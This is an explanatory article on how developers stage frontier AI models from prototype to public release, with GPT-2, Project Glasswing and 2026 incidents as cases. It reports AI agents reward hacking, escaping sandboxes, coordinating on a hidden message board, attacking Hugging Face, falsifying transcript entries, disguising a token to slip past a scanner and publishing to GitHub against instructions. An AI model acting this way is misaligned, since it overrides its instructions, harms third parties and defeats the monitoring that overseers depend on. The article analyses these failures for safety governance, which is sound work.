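# Developing Advanced AI in Three Stages: Prototype, Expansion and Deployment

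## What the prototype, expansion and deployment stages are

Companies that build advanced AI models usually release a new model in stages. A small team first trains and tests it, then the company's staff and a few chosen outsiders use it, and finally the company releases it to the general public. "Prototype", "expansion" and "deployment" are descriptive names for these three stages, not an established doctrine. No major developer or law seems to use exactly this set of names, and companies divide the stages differently.

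The practice matters most for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that British and American discussions of regulation often use "frontier model" or "foundation model" where the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model". The European term is wider because it covers any model that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks, even if it is much less capable than the leading models.

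The model passes from one stage to the next as a file of weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the file can run copies of the model on their own machines. They can often also remove the developer's protective measures, as OpenAI (2024) acknowledged in a comment to the US government. People who use the model over the internet, while the developer keeps the file, can do neither, so keeping the file gives the developer most of its control over a stage.

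### What changes between the stages

| | Prototype | Expansion | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | A small group of researchers and testers | More of the company's staff, and selected outsiders | The general public |
| How many copies run | Few, mostly for tests | Many, on real work inside the company and at its partners | As many as customers demand |
| Tools and permissions | Few, mostly in isolated or simulated systems | Real code, documents and networks, within set limits | Whatever the product offers or users connect to it |
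| Whether the developer can undo the step | Yes, by stopping the copies | Largely, by withdrawing access, though not the effects of what the model has already done | With disruption if the developer kept the weights; not at all if it published them |

The rows can change independently. For example, a developer can give very wide permissions to ten outside testers, or almost none to ten thousand employees. One model can also be in two stages at once. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that when OpenAI introduced its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it planned to start with a limited set of organisations and add paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days. The strongest cybersecurity functions would stay with a small group of trusted testers. Under that plan, most of Astra's capabilities would reach the deployment stage,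 while the most dangerous ones would remain in expansion.

The industry also uses "deployment" for a developer's use of its model for its own work, before or without public release. This internal deployment belongs to the expansion stage. The forum post *Staged release* makes a similar distinction, using "deployment" even for use exclusively within the laboratory and "release" only when there are users outside it.

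### One model from training to public release

Suppose that a company trains a model, M, and for some months only thirty researchers can use it. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. One evaluation tests whether M can break into a practice computer network, and another tests whether it stays within the folders that its instructions allow. M's behaviour in these tests may be unrepresentative because it may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

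The company has also set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its activity, isolating it from other systems or protecting its weights from theft. A real example of a threshold is OpenAI's highest one for cybersecurity, called Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at this level as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at this level.

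M now reaches the first of its two main gates, the gate to internal use. A gate is a decision point where a model must meet stated conditions before it enters the next stage. The company may require only a list of passed tests, or it may ask its researchers for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI put a gate here for Astra. Its safety overview for the model lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the measures the company took. "Alignment" here means that the model acts as its developer intends, and "blocking" implies that staff cannot use a model that fails.

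M passes, and four thousand employees begin to use it for programming and research. In the third week, an engineer notices that M looked for another way into a folder it could not open. None of the earlier tests covered this. The company carries out a rollback, which means it returns M to a more restricted stage, in this case to the thirty researchers. (Going back to an earlier version of a system is also called a rollback.) It then imposes a hold, a deliberate wait until some condition is met. In this case, M must pass a new test that the researchers build from the incident.

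OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring and gave users more control. Because the account is OpenAI's own, it is better evidence that internal use can expose failures that tests miss than that the fixes were sufficient.

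Once M is back in general use among the staff, the company offers it to fifty outside organisations. This is trusted access, which means that only vetted users can use a model or its riskier functions. Vetted users may get a less restricted version, because someone who defends a network, for example, may need functions that would be dangerous if everyone had them. For GPT-5.6, the family of models it previewed before Astra, OpenAI planned to give qualifying organisations versions with fewer safeguards than everyone else's, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

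The second main gate, to public release, comes at the end of this period. If M passes it, anyone may use the model, and if the company also publishes the weights (open weights), nobody can recall them. The conditions at a real gate can be looser than in this simplified example. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it would widen access to Astra's cybersecurity functions once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. An outsider would have trouble checking whether Astra had met such a condition.

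Holds can happen at a gate or during training or use. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a particular model over cyber concerns.

Others divide the process differently. The risk catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues has separate chapters on development, evaluation and deployment, with release and later monitoring both under deployment, though it notes that evaluation can also take place during development and after deployment. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, instead sorts systems into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. "Staged" fits slightly awkwardly in that list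 because it describes a way of moving between levels of access more than a level itself. Solaiman lists GPT-2 under staged release, for example, but notes that it may now count as downloadable.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The term entered the history of language models with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full version because people might use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a much smaller version instead, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right.

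The rest followed over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists releases of 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and finally the full 1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the final release to 5 November. Older accounts often give 117 and 345 million for the two smallest models, which are the figures from OpenAI's first posts. OpenAI later noted beside the published code that its original counts were wrong.

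OpenAI does not seem to have planned all the stages at the start. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, it revised its stance on withholding the model. It defined the term as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", intended to let people assess the models' properties, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each step.

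Between the steps, OpenAI shared the larger versions with researchers at four outside institutions, an early form of trusted access. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect its output. The standard agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, limited each partner to approved internal research, required an update every four weeks, and gave OpenAI thirty days to review a manuscript for safety concerns before the partner submitted it.

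The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small last increase made it more inclined to publish the full version. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this finding was weaker than the credibility scores because it rested largely on watching public discussion, and OpenAI conceded that well-resourced groups such as states are much harder to observe. OpenAI did not control the pace alone, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models.

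### From weaker models to fewer users

Every step of the GPT-2 release was irreversible because OpenAI published model weights each time. It could hold back only the next, stronger model. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights on its own servers and opened an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends text to the model and receives text in return (OpenAI, 2020). The service began as an invitation-only trial. Developers had to submit each application for review before it could go live, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who used the model for harassment or spam.

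OpenAI's stated reasons mixed safety and business. Revenue from the API would fund research, smaller firms would avoid the expense of running a very large model, and the company could respond to misuse and "broaden access over time". The safety reason has some later support. In a 2024 comment, OpenAI described how it and Microsoft disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. But keeping the weights also lets a company charge for each use, so it is difficult to say how much of the change was due to safety.

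Once a developer can adjust access, it no longer needs a series of smaller models to proceed in steps. *Staged release* describes how this changed the meaning of the term "staged release". For GPT-2, the term meant releasing a less powerful version before the full system. For models behind an API, it has no precise definition and may mean starting with a weaker version, a small number of users, or the full model without certain functions, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). The two meanings overlap, since GPT-2's research partners already had the full model while the public had a small one. But developers now usually keep the model the same and vary the users and permissions.

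The post's author was sceptical that the newer kind of staging did much good, because most releases were small advances on existing models, and a company that tested well before release and monitored well afterwards would have little left to discover. The author expected staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, or where companies tested or monitored badly. OpenAI's decision to class Astra as Critical suggests that, by the company's own measure, small advances can already enable such misuse, or soon will, at least in cybersecurity.

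The newer form also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, first offered the model on its servers and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after twelve days, as Solaiman recounts, so the remaining stages no longer served a purpose.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI later made gradual introduction a general principle called "iterative deployment", which its 2024 comment describes as gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands while helping society adjust. The argument is that a developer cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so it has to learn from real use. The steps are mainly successive models, and how people use one model informs the safeguards on the next. A company could follow the principle in this sense and still release each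 model to everyone at once.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the principle to a change in how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes elsewhere as AI generally smarter than humans, to arrive in one abrupt jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating current systems with more caution than their power warranted, and OpenAI now describes its handling of GPT-2 as this kind of practice. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

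Experience with earlier models may be a poor guide to a new model that can do something they could not do at all. OpenAI partly accepts this. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and it allows that some models may have to go only to trusted users or into constrained environments. It has accordingly stretched the principle of iterative deployment to cover more limited use. In July 2026 the company said that its paused long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", although that model's use had been internal and limited.

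### The two usual reasons for stages

One reason developers give for working in stages is that they can learn while harm is still limited. A fault that appears among fifty users does less damage than the same fault among fifty million, and the developer can repair it before the system reaches the larger group. OpenAI has argued that deploying less powerful versions first reduces the number of situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right".

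The other reason is to give people outside the company time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the reduced GPT-2 release as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare against misuse and let society adapt. The preparation was more specific in 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited Astra at first to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, and compares this step with the restricted release of Mythos, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

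These two purposes can require different things from a stage. To learn, a developer needs early users who resemble the later ones and feel free to report bad news. A small group of friendly partners may not meet either condition. To prepare, the right outsiders, such as software makers with flaws to repair, need to hear about the model early and have the means to act. A company that tests a model in secret for six months may learn a great deal, but the people who will have to defend themselves against misuse of the model will be no better prepared.

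## The prototype stage: training and testing a model in isolation

Most of a company's secret testing happens in the prototype stage, before staff outside the research team start using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a scheme with a similar first step, called "research". A model must pass a safety review to leave this step.

### Training and checkpoints

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a grader scores each attempt. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment consists of a task together with its tools, simulated computer and grader.

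The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to test the partly trained model or return to it if training goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February 2026. During RL on a model called Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. This is reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed training. The correction set training back three days and affected no users.

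By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat. Even afterwards, some faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

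### Testing for dangerous abilities

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares the rules that leading developers have adopted. METR found that the policies typically call for testing during training, before deployment and after it, with tests designed to draw out everything a model can do.

This last requirement creates a difficulty. A model that refuses to attack a practice network gives no information about whether it could, so developers switch off many of the safeguards for such tests. They learn how much protection a model needs by running it with less protection than the public version will have. Testing a dangerous model this way is itself dangerous, so developers have to rely on isolation.

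### Isolation and protection of the weights

Developers isolate a model with sandboxes, which are closed-off virtual computers that run the code the model writes. The isolation is rarely complete because realistic work needs tools. OpenAI, for instance, disabled internet access for some tasks but let models install software through a service inside its research network. Many sandboxes shared that service, which was connected to the internet.

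The developer also has to protect the weights, because a thief who copied them could skip every later stage. Anthropic now also warns that its own models might break out of its systems and that attackers might use AI models to break in. From early April 2026, it cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

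At the end of the stage, the company decides whether a first group of staff may use the model for real work. According to OpenAI's November description, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it cannot yet be confident of the model's alignment. Once staff use the model on real files and systems, the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product. The decision to allow internal use therefore depends on whether the model behaves reliably enough for the company to remove some of the restrictions on it.

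### The assumption that an unreleased model can do little harm

Until 2026, developers' rules applied most protections at or after release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" capability threshold. Only models at the top threshold, "Critical", also needed them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk assessment to externally deployed models, and to internally deployed ones only in some cases.

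This was a reasonable approach to misuse, since a model that only thirty researchers can access is unlikely to help a stranger build a weapon. But it addressed harm that users might do with a model more than harm the model might do by itself while carrying out a task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued for earlier checks, proposing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

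Even the claim about users was weaker than it seemed, because developers give many people access to models outside the public product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left its biological-weapons filters off in chats with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. It had been deploying models with those filters since May 2025.

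### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a difficult set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The models ran as agents, copies that use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also tested.

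OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and some reached the internet through flaws in the shared service. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the research group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many agents joined the attack even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, while a few refused.

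Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and limited internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took the shared service offline after agents had gained control of it, then made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The leaders who handled that response did not know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI detected the later activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.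 A developer can halt a prototype more easily than a released product, but the people who can halt it need to know what is happening.

### What the investigators concluded about the cause

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour:

- reward hacking
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication
- adoption of goals from other agents

The tasks contributed to the incident. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. The agents had no safe way to give up, and OpenAI found that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

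METR's investigators report that, within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and took it to mean that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not built that check into its version, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, and the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

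The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver. METR's investigators concluded that the attack was mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. If they are right, keeping answer keys off the internet would not have prevented the attack. A developer would have to address the wider tendency to work on the scoring system instead of the task.

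That tendency seems to have come at least partly from training. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. METR could not confirm this because the training was outside the scope of its investigation. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Their report is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did in July, but it does not cover how the behaviour arose or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate.

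An experiment at Anthropic supports the training explanation. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that it knew models could cheat. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, so the flawed environments probably caused the difference. Several of Anthropic's public models also misbehaved less. The evidence comes from simulations, though, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

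OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. When it reran the tests with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It had not been monitoring these tests for signs of misbehaviour in the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Later, OpenAI replayed the July activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, so it should do well on a replay.

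On 30 July, Anthropic reported a different kind of incident, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times. An outside tester had mistakenly left the internet connection open, and the models had been told they had none. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. It later conceded in its alignment assessment that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

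The old assumption therefore failed at two companies. At OpenAI, models broke through the isolation, and at Anthropic, nobody noticed that part of the isolation was missing. Both failures happened without a malicious user or a public release.

### The holds that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work over the summer. OpenAI announced its holds on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic described its own on 31 August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers another pause at OpenAI in September.

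| Hold | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL training | The Hugging Face incident, and early signs that Astra might reach Critical | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | The same | One large run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
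| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | Unauthorised access by Claude models | Outside tests of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Over by 31 August | Stronger sandboxes, live monitoring, and new rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic, RL environments | The same | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A detector for escape attempts, plus manual review of some environments |
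| OpenAI, September pause | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | RL training and internal running of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests of the isolation, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

During the summer holds, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while its largest run was on hold, partly to gather the evidence it wanted before restarting that run. It also reviewed research jobs one by one and let each resume once the job met the new security rules. When the largest run restarted on 28 August, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

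The conditions about equipment are easier to assess than those about the model. An engineer can check whether a cluster still has a route to the internet. "More evidence of alignment" is vaguer, and OpenAI's two announcements about the largest run do not specify what result would have been good enough, so outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it met its own condition.

The summer repairs looked less effective in September, when one of OpenAI's models reached the live internet again about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run. Containment was still inadequate, but detection had improved a great deal. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the agents had been active on the internet for eleven days before OpenAI traced what was happening.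 The September figures are also more convincing than those from the replay because OpenAI did not know in advance what this model would do.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems, a practice called red-teaming. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors, though this leaves open the possibility of a more difficult route.

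The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, the independent reviewers METR and Redwood also found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

By 18 November, OpenAI had resumed frontier training under tighter conditions. The company now considers it responsible to train such models only without live internet access. It monitors every internal deployment that uses tools and continues to test its isolation with its strongest models. It also cited GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, as an example of a model it had held back to meet its safety standards. Anthropic had resumed most RL by the end of August.

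### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, while its most capable models were still paused, OpenAI proposed a more permanent check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned behaviour.

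The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the details. For alignment training, developers would remove faulty tasks from their training data, penalise models that attack their test environments, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They would also keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. Otherwise, a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning for the grader, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

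To test containment, developers would have checkpoints from the training run attack the sandbox and the systems around it. This makes sense because a weaker model might miss a hole that the new one could find. But it also means directing a potentially dangerous model to try to escape, so OpenAI would require a safety analysis first. Monitoring would include live detection, automatic pauses after serious alerts, and records that agents cannot alter. The July incident shows why such records matter. METR's investigators found that about 7% of the agents they studied had falsified some entries in their own transcripts, though only in small tests.

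The proposal would add a check during the prototype stage, before training continues. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model below the Critical level could finish training before OpenAI had to apply the safeguards for a High model. The added check could halt training while a model is still acquiring a dangerous ability or habit, when a rollback may lose only a few days of work. It would also have applied to the research model behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so a check before release would not have covered it.

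However, the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment or evaluations such as ExploitGym. A safety case for the earlier training run might have revealed the increase in unauthorised communication, but the July tests would have needed a separate check. OpenAI's later rules partly fill this gap by requiring monitoring during evaluations too. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases, which goes further than stating an aspiration, although outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding they are.

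### The cost of waiting, and the objection about rivals

OpenAI said the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a total. It did estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On that estimate, a company that spends $100 million running models in training and tests would spend about $20 million more to monitor them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during its spring effort, and its product teams paused most new features.

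Holds can also delay safety work. Researchers need to run models to study how they misbehave, and a company that suspends its cyber evaluations can't use them to learn how dangerous a model is until it resumes them. OpenAI tried to limit this delay by moving safety and alignment research to its new, more secure systems first.

A common objection to holds is that if one company waits and a rival does not, the careful one may lose customers, staff and influence, and the dangerous ability arrives anyway. OpenAI's statements partly support this objection. In its cybersecurity action plan, the company wrote that advanced cyber capabilities were unlikely to remain with a few American laboratories for long, and in August it predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon match its own.

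How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the hold. A company that stops because its sandbox leaks prevents an accident with its own model whatever its rivals do, but if it stops to give the rest of the world time to prepare, a rival's release can take away most of that time. The 2026 holds were mainly meant to prevent accidents and lasted days or weeks, so the objection is not a strong argument against them. It would be stronger against a hold of six months or a year.

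Anthropic draws a related distinction between pacing within a company, which is how it describes its own holds, and pacing across the field, which it says needs coordination between government and industry that others can verify. Verification would be especially difficult at this stage because competitors have little means of seeing whether a training run inside another company's data centre has stopped, whereas a public release is visible to everyone.

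## The expansion stage: company-wide use and selected outside users

Use of a model can expand both inside and outside the company. Inside, more employees use it, more copies run at once, and the copies work on longer tasks with wider permissions. Outside, the developer gives access to partners it has invited or vetted. Internal and external use carry different risks. An employee's copy may be able to reach the company's own code and computing clusters. An outside partner's copy usually can't, but the partner may use it on systems the developer never sees.

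| | Inside the company | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Staff, often a limited group at first | Invited organisations, or applicants who pass a check |
| What the developer monitors | The model's actions over a whole working session | Exchanges with the model, for signs of misuse |
| What it can switch off | One session, or the model for all staff | One account, one partner's access or the whole programme |
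| What it hopes to learn | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | Whether the safeguards suit legitimate users, and what flaws the partners find |

### Longer tasks inside the company

Many controls on AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user before allowing sensitive ones. This is reasonable for an assistant that takes ten steps while a person watches. But a model that works alone for several days takes far more steps than anyone will read, and each step can look acceptable even when the overall result is something nobody would have approved. OpenAI reached this conclusion in July 2026 from its experience with the long-running model it had withdrawn from internal use.

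OpenAI had designed the model to work without supervision for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The persistence that helps a model with a problem like this also helps it get around obstacles its developer put there on purpose.

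One incident occurred in an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and published its work.

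OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did little harm because it contained only a useful training method. But if it had contained customer data or an attack program, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

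In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, but their solutions were private. It tried to fetch them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, which kept the complete token hidden from the scanner.

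The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone who read those comments would have understood the problem at once, but the scanner only looked for strings that resembled tokens. This is a good reason to monitor models' reasoning as well as their actions, at least while they write down their intentions this openly.

### The withdrawal and the limited return

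After incidents like these, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment, built new evaluations from the failures and changed the training. It had found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that some of the misbehaviour came from forgetting instructions rather than from a settled tendency to ignore people, although forgetting would not explain why the model disguised a token to get past a scanner.

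OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole session and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue. An engineer who is in a hurry and has seen several false alarms may dismiss a correct one. Anthropic's reviewers made this mistake with warnings about faulty training environments.

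To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, without a good reason, the model connected to other machines under its user's account and tried and failed to access other employees' machines.

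"Low severity" describes the damage, which was minimal, better than it describes the behaviour. A model that tries to access other employees' machines for no good reason is still crossing the kind of boundary that had led OpenAI to withdraw it. The replay was also a limited test. OpenAI gave no detection rates and acknowledged that a replayed model does not always attempt the same action again.

The company then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It did not disclose how many employees were using the model or how long the pause had lasted, so it is hard to judge how much use that observation covers. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt people less often.

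The attack on Hugging Face happened during those same weeks, in tests where OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning. The company had learned that persistent models need close monitoring and was closely monitoring its employees' sessions, but not everywhere else its models were running. This mistake is easy to make during internal expansion because copies spread across many teams, each of which may have its own tools and rules. To control this stage, a developer needs to know where every copy is running and who is responsible for it.

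### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of outside expansion. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. Willison (2026) explained Anthropic's reasoning the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic considered it so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare.

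The programme, Project Glasswing, was for organisations whose software and infrastructure very large numbers of people depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Nearly 50 partners took part at first, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, bringing the possible total to roughly 200.

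Much of a security researcher's legitimate work looks like an attack. So Anthropic used automated classifiers to monitor the partners' exchanges for misuse but did not block them, according to a third-party summary of its safety document for the model, also titled *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic therefore depended on choosing trustworthy partners beforehand and noticing misuse afterwards. If a partner's employee had asked for something harmful, the model might have provided it before anyone at Anthropic could react.

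These partners were well placed to prepare for the model's abilities, but less suited to showing Anthropic how the model would behave with later users. A security team at Microsoft uses a model differently from a student or a small business, and probably makes fewer careless mistakes. If Anthropic later released the model to everyone, it would have learned a good deal from the Glasswing trial about finding software flaws, but much less about ordinary use.

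### GPT-5.5-Cyber and trusted access

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April 2026 with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests, then relaxed some of those safeguards for people it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) describes three levels of access.

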